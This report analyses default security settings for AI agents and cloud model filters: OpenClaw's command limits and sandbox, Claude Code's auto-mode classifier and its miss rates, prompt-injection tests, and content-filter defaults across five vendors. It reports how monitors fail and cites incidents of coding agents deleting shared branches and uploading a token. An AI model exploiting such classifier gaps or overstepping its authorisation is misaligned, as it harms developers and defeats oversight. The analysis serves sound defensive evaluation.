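When a configuration file doesn't mention a control, OpenClaw uses the default of whichever version is running. Two of the three defaults changed in the ten weeks before the survey, in opposite directions.

| Control | Missing entry before the change | Missing entry in the version current on 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway login | No login, local connections only | OpenClaw creates and saves a token |
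| Command limits | Only listed commands run; OpenClaw asks about others | Any command runs without a prompt |
| Sandbox | Off | Off |

The earlier command limits appear in a code change, *fix: default exec security to allowlist*. In early April, OpenClaw (2026) announced in the release notes for version 2026.4.2 that commands on the owner's machine would run in "YOLO mode" ("you only live once") by default, with no limits or prompts.

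A file with no command limits could therefore belong to an owner who had the limits by default in March and lost them when updating in April. The survey doesn't report which version each owner was running. It is also unclear how many ordinary installations the old limits covered, because they applied to commands run directly on the machine, while the documentation at the time gave the sandbox as the default place to run commands, even though the sandbox was opt-in.

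The survey could also have missed limits that owners had set. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a second file, `exec-approvals.json`, can also restrict commands, and the stricter of the two files applies. Zhang and colleagues collected only the main configuration file, so they would have counted an owner who set limits only in the second file as having none.

The survey also did not count tool profiles, which are preset lists of the tools an agent may use. In version 2026.3.2, the setup program gave new installations the "messaging" profile, which OpenClaw also uses in its recommended secure configuration. Later in March, OpenClaw's setup guide listed the "coding" profile instead. Two people who accepted every default a few weeks apart could therefore have agents with different abilities, but the survey would classify them the same way.

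### Did the survey look for the right sandbox setting?

The sandbox is off by default, so a missing entry should mean that the agent runs without one. But Zhang and colleagues describe checking for a setting called `tools.sandbox`, while OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* lists the setting as `agents.defaults.sandbox`, or a similar entry for an individual agent. If the researchers searched only for `tools.sandbox`, they would have found no sandboxes however many people used them. They may have checked the correct setting and described it loosely, but until someone repeats the search, their count of zero is weak evidence.

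OpenClaw still had the sandbox off by default in September 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*. Probably few owners turn it on, because doing so takes extra software and some knowledge of containers. To turn it on, owners set an option before running the setup script, according to a copy of the Docker installation guide published by openskynet. If the script can't finish preparing the sandbox, it turns the sandbox off again, so an owner who doesn't check could end up without one.

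Zhang and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default and letting owners opt out. That would protect people who never look at the setting, but OpenClaw's developers would have to decide what happens on a computer without Docker. OpenClaw could refuse to run commands, which would make the agent much less useful, or run them without the sandbox, which would leave the people least likely to notice unprotected.

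### Personality templates

OpenClaw users also copy templates for `SOUL.md`, a file that describes the agent's personality, values and limits in ordinary language. OpenClaw gives this file to the model at the start of every session. Zhang and colleagues downloaded all 393 `SOUL.md` templates from the two largest community collections and scanned them automatically for security instructions. They found some in 177 files (45%), such as a rule never to record secret keys or a refusal to discuss certain topics. No file told the agent to protect its own configuration from changes requested by other agents.

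A personality file doesn't change the login, the command limits or the sandbox, although the researchers say that these templates "propagate insecure defaults". Someone who copies one of these files keeps whatever settings OpenClaw already had, including the token from the setup program. The collections contain no `openclaw.json` files. A security instruction in a personality file works only if the model follows it, whereas the software enforces a command limit whatever the model does. The 55% figure shows that template authors often leave security out, but it doesn't show how many agents use these templates or what those agents can do.

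The samples in OpenClaw's documentation are stricter than its defaults. In May 2026, the example approvals file blocked commands unless the owner had made an exception, while an installation without an approvals file ran every command. OpenClaw's security guide that month also offered a "hardened baseline" to paste in, which restricts the gateway to the local machine, requires a token and blocks commands. Copying this baseline would make a deployer safer than changing nothing, but the survey found command limits in only three files, so few of the people who publish their settings seem to have copied it in full.

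### Half an hour a day of approvals

Zhang and colleagues found 14 GitHub reports from February to April 2026 of problems with OpenClaw's approval prompts. One owner estimated that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day and "downgraded", which could mean choosing a looser setting or returning to an older version. Another turned the limits off and found that this had no effect. In a third case, choosing "Always Allow" for a harmless command that displays the user's name in effect removed the limits, because it permanently approved the shell, the program that runs other commands.

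These reports come from people who had complaints, so they can't show how disruptive approvals are for the average owner. Some of the lost time may also have been due to a bug. According to the release notes for version 2026.4.1 (OpenClaw, 2026), "allow-always" had been working like "allow-once", so owners had to approve the same command repeatedly. That version fixed the bug, but version 2026.4.2 removed the prompts by default, so owners had little time to find out whether approvals were bearable once they worked properly.

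OpenClaw justifies the new default by saying that the agent serves one trusted owner. Its security guide calls running commands without prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". That is reasonable for an agent that reads only its owner's messages, but OpenClaw also reads web pages and messages from other people, and trusting the owner doesn't make those safe. The guide recommends a sandbox or a separate machine for strong protection, but the default installation provides neither.

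The company has since offered alternatives without restoring the prompts. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduces an opt-in "auto" mode, which applies the owner's rules first and then reviews low-risk commands that the rules don't cover. The post states, "We are not changing the default today", but adds that auto mode could become the default for more users if it proves useful. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.8.1 describe a page where owners can see and withdraw permissions they have given to recurring tasks. In September 2026, OpenClaw's documentation still stated that the default was to run every command without asking.

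The login became stricter and the command limits looser within the same few months, probably because logging in inconveniences people much less than approving commands. An owner pastes in a token once, but approval prompts keep appearing for as long as the agent is working. Programming tools have the same problem with approvals.

### How many gateways are on the internet

Many people heard of OpenClaw's security problems through a count of more than 135,000 exposed instances. SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels and published the results on a dashboard updated every 15 minutes. On 9 February 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 internet addresses with exposed panels. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives more than 40,000 instances for the first 24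 hours of scanning. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the total had passed 135,000 by 12 February.

SecurityScorecard attributes the growth to new users. OpenClaw was spreading quickly, but new users can't easily explain a rise of more than 100,000 in three days, especially as the project's own data, which could miss many installations, showed about 40,000 active instances in April. More likely, the early scans were incomplete, or the dashboard kept counting gateways after they had disappeared or changed address, as the long-running Ollama scan may have done.

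Censys, another company that scans the internet, reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) that it had identified 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January by the title of the control panel's web page. longform.social reports that Censys' count had risen to 63,070 by 31 March, and describes a broader method that also examines certificates and other parts of a server's response. The number of exposed instances probably grew over those two months, but part of the threefold increase could come from the change in method. A later and much larger figure, 605,904, comes from fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*. That page is a poor guide to the trend because it promotes a hosting service for agents and doesn't make clear how it counted.

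These totals don't measure how many gateways strangers could use, because a control panel's page can have a recognisable title and still ask for a token. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a case from January in which a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels. The researcher could read the passwords and keys for connected applications, and gained full control of the agent's container by chatting with the agent. Hundreds is far fewer than 135,000, but nobody seems to have tested whether the larger group had working logins.

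Accounts of how the gateways became public also conflict. Constantinescu writes that OpenClaw listens on every network by default, but according to Censys and OpenClaw's code, an ordinary installation listens only on its own machine. OpenClaw's *Security* acknowledged in October 2026 that its container images do accept outside connections by default, and told owners to add a login. The scans don't distinguish containers from ordinary installations whose owners had changed the listening address.

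An owner can also expose a gateway without changing its address, by putting a proxy in front of it. The gateway may then treat requests from the internet as if they came from programs on its own machine, which it trusts more. According to OpenClaw's May security guide, the gateway guards against this by not treating a request as local if it comes through a proxy the owner hasn't listed as trusted. It rejects such a request if the login is off.

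## Permission settings in coding agents

Like OpenClaw's owners, developers who use coding agents have to decide how much the agent may do without asking. An agent that is fixing a bug may search the project, edit several files, install a package, run the tests and upload the result to GitHub. It does much of this through the shell, where it can do almost anything the developer could, including deleting files outside the project, sending private code elsewhere and using passwords saved on the machine.

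Coding agents can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents involving the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster.

Besides sandboxes, vendors have several ways to limit an agent. A *permission prompt* pauses the agent until the developer approves an action, and a *permission rule* allows or blocks a type of action in advance. The newest control is a *classifier*, here a second AI model that reviews actions in the developer's place.

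### Defaults in five coding tools

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 21 agent systems as they stood in April 2026. It calls a default *open* if the agent may do anything until the user restricts it, *partial* if common actions run freely but dangerous ones need approval, and *closed* if the agent may do nothing until the user allows it.

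| Tool | Default in April 2026 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Reads files freely; asks before edits and commands | Partial |
| Cursor | Edits files freely; asks before shell commands | Partial |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Works freely inside a sandbox without network access; asks before going beyond it | Closed |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Starts in a restricted mode that asks before every action | Closed |
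| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | Works only in directories the developer has marked as trusted | Closed |

None of the five was open by default. Aider, another coding tool, was open because it had no sandbox. Wang and colleagues also list Cursor's Auto-Run and Copilot CLI's "YOLO mode" as open, but developers have to turn those on.

The classes don't show how often a tool interrupts its user. Codex is classed as closed, but it let the agent edit files and run commands inside the sandbox without a prompt, while Claude Code, in the looser class, asked about each edit and command. A developer who never changed the settings probably saw fewer prompts with Codex and also had a firmer limit on the damage the agent could do. The line between partial and closed is also unclear, since Wang and colleagues elsewhere describe both Gemini CLI and Claude Code as asking about every action.

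Parts of the comparison are already out of date. Codex had an "Auto-review" mode by July 2026, and Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August.

### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative on 24 March, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of most permission prompts. Anthropic released it as an opt-in preview and still recommended using it in isolated environments.

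Less than five months later, auto mode was the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers, and developers who used Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in. Version 2.1.283, which came out shortly after 24 September judging by the order of entries in Anthropic's changelog, ended that exception. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that from this version, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and provider. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which was checked against the software in November, says the same.

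Developers who had never chosen a default got auto mode and a notice about it. Those who had chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. The old mode, now called Manual, is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law and for automated runs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. In those runs, an action that needs approval fails unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

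Whether Anthropic loosened or tightened the default depends on what developers had been doing with the prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic based its argument for the change on *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when people must approve many routine actions. In March 2026 it reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, and Anthropic took this to suggest that many users were approving prompts without reading them.

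But a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests. In a test, Anthropic's own classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it let through a larger share than the users did.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a request to run the tests, and a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% doesn't establish growing fatigue, because the users, the models and the mix of requests may also have changed.

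Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. For these developers, the old default of prompting for permission had partly stopped working, much as it had for the OpenClaw owners who found approvals too slow.

Uninformative prompts also cause some bad approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, and some reports fell into both groups. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do, so even an attentive developer would have to open the file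 to find out.

Users can also supervise an agent without approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than other users did. They may have been watching the work as it happened instead of approving it step by step, a form of supervision that approval rates don't measure.

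### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any permission rules the developer has set. It then lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project, since the developer can review and undo such edits. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. It receives the developer's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and command output the agent has read. This is meant to keep the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and to keep an attacker's text from reaching the classifier. A separate check scans incoming text for planted instructions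 and warns the agent about them.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, deploying to a live system, or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It also judges whether the developer authorised the specific action. In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches from a shared repository, because the developer may have meant only the local ones. When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

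Anthropic published these error rates when auto mode was new:

| Test set | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions in which the agent had overstepped | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

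The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic could have shipped a stricter default but chose one that interrupts less, so the miss rate is partly the result of a product decision. That choice is easy to defend if people turn off controls that get in their way.

The 17% figure is the most relevant of these but also the least precise, because it is based on only 52 examples. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the developer had agreed to. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

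### The test with 1,053 people

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

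The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the result. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before much fatigue could have set in.

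The test setting probably explains some of that. The testers had none of their own files to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Some may not have known the commands well enough to see the danger. A developer with a week of unsaved work has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic does not report how many developers catch such commands in their own projects, which is the figure that matters most for choosing a default. The same method of changing only the text could measure it safely if the developers agreed to take part.

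The comparison is also one-sided. Every session contained a dangerous command, and the published result covers only whether the reviewer stopped it, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate makes it very unlikely that this classifier did so, but that rate comes from an earlier test on Anthropic employees' work, and the company has changed the classifier since. Including harmless commands that look alarming would have measured both missed dangers and false alarms, for people and the classifier, in the same test. It would also help to know who chose the dangerous commands, because commands resembling the examples in the classifier's rules would have favoured the classifier.

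The classifier missed 116 commands, or 11%. The testers caught only six of these, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total caught in this experiment only from 937 to 943. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

These weaknesses make the gap between 13.6% and 89% a poor estimate of the difference in ordinary work, but they would have to be severe to change which figure is higher. I expect careful developers, but not distracted ones, to do much better than the testers.

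### Evidence from real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

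This comparison uses real projects, but the developers chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review actions manually on critical systems. If developers followed that advice, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents simply because more of them involved live databases. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), since keen users may have adopted it first.

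Two outside companies also ran tests, though Anthropic arranged both and published the results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

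Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. This is a good result for Claude Code but weak evidence for auto mode, because the same Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks bypassed. Automatic review made a more visible difference in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

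Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since an agent that can run unattended for hours is a more valuable product. But it has published results unfavorable to auto mode, including the 17% miss rate. Independent researchers could provide stronger evidence by repeating the comparison with developers who know their own code.

### The case for asking a person

Wang and colleagues argue that an AI model should help people make these decisions but shouldn't make them alone, mainly because a developer's request often leaves out information a reviewer needs. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may touch the customer database, and a more capable model can't recover a preference the developer never expressed. Anthropic's analysis supports this, since most of the classifier's mistakes concerned what the developer had agreed to.

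They also warn that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model that monitors it. Auto mode reduces this risk by withholding web pages and command output from the classifier, but Apollo's results show that some attacks still get through. A rule that limits the agent to one directory doesn't depend on a model's judgement, because software can check every file access against it.

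The paper also treated industry practice as evidence for human review, because none of the 21 systems relied on an automatic check of whether each action matched the user's request. That argument is now weaker. Anthropic had released a preview of such a check a few weeks before the paper's April cut-off, and the check is now the default in one of the most prominent tools the paper studied.

They say the old prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and they would rather have software approve routine actions and ask a person about the risky ones. Auto mode already sorts actions this way, but it usually blocks a risky action and lets the agent try something else instead of asking. With so few false alarms, asking a person would add few prompts. It is uncertain whether developers would read them. The testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, but users often reject plans,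 which suggests that they pay more attention to rarer and more substantial questions.

A sandbox would reduce the need for either kind of review. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic objects that a sandbox takes work to maintain, because developers have to configure each new capability, and that tasks that need the network or the rest of the machine don't work inside it. Developers can use a sandbox and auto mode together. For tasks that do work inside the sandbox, it still limits the damage when a reviewer makes a mistake.

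### Permission rules in shared files

When a developer clicks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file. The rule has to be broad enough to cover similar commands, so one click can permit every use of a program. A project can also include a settings file, and everyone who works on the project or copies it gets those rules.

Developers normally keep their personal settings file, `settings.local.json`, out of shared repositories, but some publish it by accident. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports that 428 of about 46,500 npm packages contained one, and that 33 of those files included credentials. In one case, a saved permission contained a username, password and email address, presumably because the developer had approved a command that included them.

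Two studies of published settings found very different levels of permissiveness. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a Red Hat study, examined 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,660 were "setups", which combine at least two kinds of agent configuration, and the rest were collections of reusable instructions. Only 67 setups (2.5%) had a broad execution grant, a rule that lets the agent run anything through a shell, a programming language or a similar tool. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 personal Claude Code settings files from GitHub and found that 22.2% allowed the deletion command `rm` with any target.

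| | Kapner and colleagues | UpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | January 2026 |
| What they counted | Repositories with agent setups, including many without a permissions file | Personal permissions files |
| How the sample arose | Mostly repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools | Files that developers usually keep private |
| Permission behind the main figure | Running almost any program | Deleting files |
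| Share | 2.5% | 22.2% |

Much of the gap comes from the denominator. Only 533 of the Red Hat setups contained settings or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points), and the 67 broad grants are 12.6% of those. The two studies also counted different permissions. UpGuard's closest equivalent is the 14.5% of files that allowed any Python program. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Kapner and colleagues also counted several other languages and tools, and some of their 533 setups may have had hooks but no permission rules.

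The files probably also differ. People who publish a setup for others have a reason to tidy it first, whereas a personal file gains a rule each time its owner gets tired of a prompt. Neither sample represents developers in general, most of whom publish no settings. In Anthropic's usage data from June 2026, nearly half of active users had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and rules for whole programming languages were common among them. So the public files probably don't overstate how common such rules are.

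UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), exaggerates what the files show. UpGuard counted files, not developers, and one developer may have published several. Permission to delete files is also much narrower than unrestricted access to a workstation. According to Claude Code's current documentation, no permission rule can approve the most destructive deletions, such as erasing the user's whole home directory.

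UpGuard found that 29% of files allowed any use of `find`, a search command that can also run other programs, and treated this as a serious risk. In the Red Hat study, Kapner and colleagues originally counted such rules too, but removed 62 findings after learning from Anthropic's documentation that these rules don't approve the uses of `find` that run programs or delete files. A second program they had written to check the first had made the same mistake. Neither study measured whether an agent had ever used a broad permission to do harm.

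The more common problem in the Red Hat sample was unpinned MCP packages. In 260 setups (9.8% of the sample and 24.5% of those with any MCP configuration), a file named an MCP server without specifying a version. Two people who copy the same file may then run different code, and a malicious new release could reach both without any change to the file. Kapner and colleagues recommend specifying the version and reviewing updates, much as the MCP project does.

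Anthropic has since made copied settings less dangerous. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules that allow a whole shell or programming language, because they would let commands skip the classifier. It applies them again if the developer returns to Manual mode. A project's settings files can no longer start a session in auto mode or with permission checks bypassed. Rules that forbid an action still apply in every mode. A project could use them to protect everyone who copies it, but only 1.1% of the files UpGuard collected contained any.

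## Content filters on cloud models: on at Microsoft, off at Google

Claude Code's classifier reviews what an agent does. Cloud providers also use classifiers to screen prompts and responses, but they differ on whether to turn this screening on by default. Microsoft turns it on for Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, and deployers need Microsoft's approval to turn the main filters off. Google's Gemini API, which developers use to build on Gemini models, also filtered by default until Google began switching the default to off in September 2024.

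### How a filter differs from a refusal

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the user then sees the refusal as an ordinary answer. A content filter consists of one or more separate classifiers that the vendor runs alongside the model. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the classifiers rate each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a rating reaches the threshold for its category, the service returns an error instead of an answer. Otherwise the model answers, and the classifiers check the answer too.

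An attacker who gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse still has to get the answer past the filter's classifier. But the filter can fail while the model keeps working. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message in the part of the response that reports the filter's results. Microsoft advises deployers to check for that message, because otherwise the chatbot will seem to be working normally.

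These filters run on the vendor's servers, so they don't protect models that deployers download and run themselves.

### Probability and severity

A filter can rate text by how likely it is to be harmful or by how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get the higher probability rating, although many readers would consider the second more severe. The Gemini API's filters use only probability, so they could block the first sentence and allow the second.

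Azure's levels measure severity. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for customers who use Gemini through Google's cloud business, describes filters that rate both the probability and the severity of harm. By default, they block an answer if either rating reaches the threshold. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives friendly insults as an example of high probability with low severity, and medical or historical discussions of violence as an example of low probability with high severity. A deployer who moves a "medium" threshold from one of these services to another therefore changes the rule.

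Microsoft's names for its thresholds can also mislead. *Configure content filters* says the strictest setting blocks content of low, medium and high severity. But Microsoft's overview of guardrails calls the "Low" setting "least restrictive", even though the same table says it flags everything from low severity upwards. The labels are almost certainly reversed. A cautious deployer who trusted them and chose "High" would let through medium-severity content that the default blocks.

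### Microsoft's default and who can change it

For text models, Microsoft applies the medium threshold to all four categories by default, which blocks prompts and answers of medium or high severity and allows those of low severity. By default, it also checks prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) and answers for known text and code that may be under copyright.

| Change | Who can make it |
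|---|---|
| Block low-severity content as well | Any customer |
| Block only high-severity content | Any customer |
| Turn off the jailbreak or copyright checks | Any customer |
| Turn off the filter for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Keep the ratings for those four categories but block nothing | Customers with Microsoft's approval |

Customers thus need Microsoft's approval to turn off the four main filters, and few can even apply. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. According to its guide for the classic portal, customers cannot currently become managed customers. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* (nonplasmic, 2025), a customer who found the filters too strict reports that Microsoft turned down a request to remove them, though one forum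 post can't show how often that happens.

Microsoft's approval requirement doesn't cover every safety control. Any customer can turn off jailbreak detection, although the four main filters would still check the answer that a successful jailbreak produced. Customers can also turn off the copyright checks without approval, but in some cases they would lose the protection of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which gives them a reason to keep the default.

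Microsoft's detector for indirect attacks, its term for prompt injections hidden in documents, is off by default. The engineer who built a support chatbot from Microsoft's quickstart would have filters for hateful and violent language but none for instructions planted in the company's files. Microsoft may have a practical reason for this default. The detector works only if the developer formats the documents in the prompt in a particular way, so turning it on for everyone wouldn't help developers who hadn't done that.

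Adding a guardrail to an agent can also remove existing filters. On Microsoft's agent service, an agent inherits the guardrail of its underlying model, but if the developer assigns the agent its own guardrail, that replaces the model's completely. A developer who creates a guardrail just to scan an agent's tools could unintentionally weaken the screening of its conversations.

### How Google's default became "Off"

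Google made the change in stages.

| Date | Models | Default for the adjustable filters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | All Gemini models | "Block some": blocks content with a medium or high probability of harm |
| 24 September 2024 | New versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | Filters not applied |
| 2025, with Gemini 2.0 | Newer stable models | "Block none"; other models kept "Block some" |
| By autumn 2026 | Gemini 2.5 and later | "Off" |

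Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced Google's first change in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*. They said it would let developers "determine the configuration best suited for their use case." But developers could already set a threshold for each request, so the change affected only those who hadn't set one. Some developers were pleased anyway, including the software blogger Simon Willison, who called it "a welcome change".

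Google now gives a different reason for leaving the extra filters off, "the model's inherent safety", meaning that Gemini's own training makes them unnecessary for most applications. Tests of the model's behavior could confirm or refute this claim, but Google doesn't cite any in its guide to the settings.

In mid-2024, when the filters were on by default, Google told developers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently required it, because the default suited most uses. It gives nearly the same advice today, although the filters are now off by default. If people treat a default as a recommendation, this advice strengthens the effect. A developer who followed it both times would no longer have a filter.

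Neither "Block none" nor "Off" blocks anything, but only "Block none" returns the filter's ratings of the content, which a developer can log or use to build a custom filter. Before the default changed from "Block none" to "Off", a developer inspecting a response could see that Google was rating it for harassment or hate speech. Google Cloud restricts "Block none" to some users, so its other customers can't get the ratings without the blocking.

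Google's documentation sometimes lagged behind changes to its defaults. During the Gemini 2.0 period, Google's guide listed "Block none" as the default for newer models, but a few paragraphs earlier it described the default as blocking content with a medium or higher probability of harm. Google Cloud's guide still marks the medium threshold as the default in one list, although it gives "Off" elsewhere for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. A careful deployer could read either guide and wrongly conclude that a filter was on.

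Even deployers who set their own thresholds may have lost some protection in the first change. On Google Cloud's forum, a user named ChrisMICDUP described sending the same message, with swearing and a death threat, to the old and new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the same code and settings. The old version's filter rated the message high for harassment and dangerous content and stopped the response. The new version's filter rated it no higher than low in any category. This is one test of one message, but it fits Google Cloud's policy of tying each filter to a model version, so an upgrade can change how a filter rates content.

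Some protections stay on whatever the developer chooses. The Gemini API always blocks what Google calls core harms, such as content that endangers children. Google's guide for app developers also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms covered by protections nobody can disable.

### One chatbot on five services

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers models from many companies through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, but a developer has to create a guardrail and name it in each request to the model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a free Moderation API, which is also opt-in. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists the classifiers on the company's recent models as "always on".

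Suppose a developer builds a support chatbot on Azure OpenAI with the default filter settings, then moves it to each of the other services and keeps the defaults there too.

| Service | Filter for hate, sexual content, violence and similar material | Other checks that run anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | On, at the medium threshold | Jailbreak and copyright checks; monitoring for abuse |
| Gemini API | Off | Blocking of core harms |
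| Amazon Bedrock | None | Automated abuse detection, including for images of child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI API | None | Checks on some biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests |
| Anthropic API | No separate filter for each category; one classifier covers "general harms" | Classifiers for cyber and biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning |

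Suppose a customer types that old people shouldn't be hired to work with computers, which is close to one of Microsoft's examples of medium-severity hate. Azure rejects the message. On Gemini, Bedrock and OpenAI's own API, the message reaches the model, and the reply depends on the model's training and the developer's instructions. It probably reaches the model on Anthropic's API too, but the category "general harms" is too broad to be sure.

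The developer is unlikely to notice the loss of Azure's filter after moving to Gemini, because the chatbot still works and may return fewer errors than before. A developer moving in the other direction would soon notice the filter, because some messages would start to fail. Anthropic's classifiers are easier to miss because a refusal arrives as a successful response with a special marker, so monitoring that only counts errors won't detect it.

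The services are more alike in how they handle the most serious misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the company may block apparent child sexual abuse material and report it to the authorities. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says a response may be delayed or withheld while an automated check runs. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning and can eventually cut off its access to the model. Developers can opt in to sending an anonymised identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. A deployer who never learns about this option could lose access because of a few customers.

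The vendors differ mainly over material that might upset a deployer's users or embarrass the deployer. The right threshold depends on the application, since a homework helper for children needs a stricter one than a tool for crime writers. This is a good argument for letting deployers choose, but it doesn't settle what the default should be for those who don't.

### Harmless work that gets blocked

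In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* (Pierre-Yves, 2025), a developer describes instructing a French-language chatbot to ask new users whether they prefer the formal or informal word for "you". Azure's filter blocked the instruction as medium-severity sexual content. Microsoft trained and tested the four main classifiers in eight languages, including French, and warns that quality may vary in others. Another user in the same thread was trying to summarise publications about wartime Sri Lanka and found the filter flagged half the material for violence.

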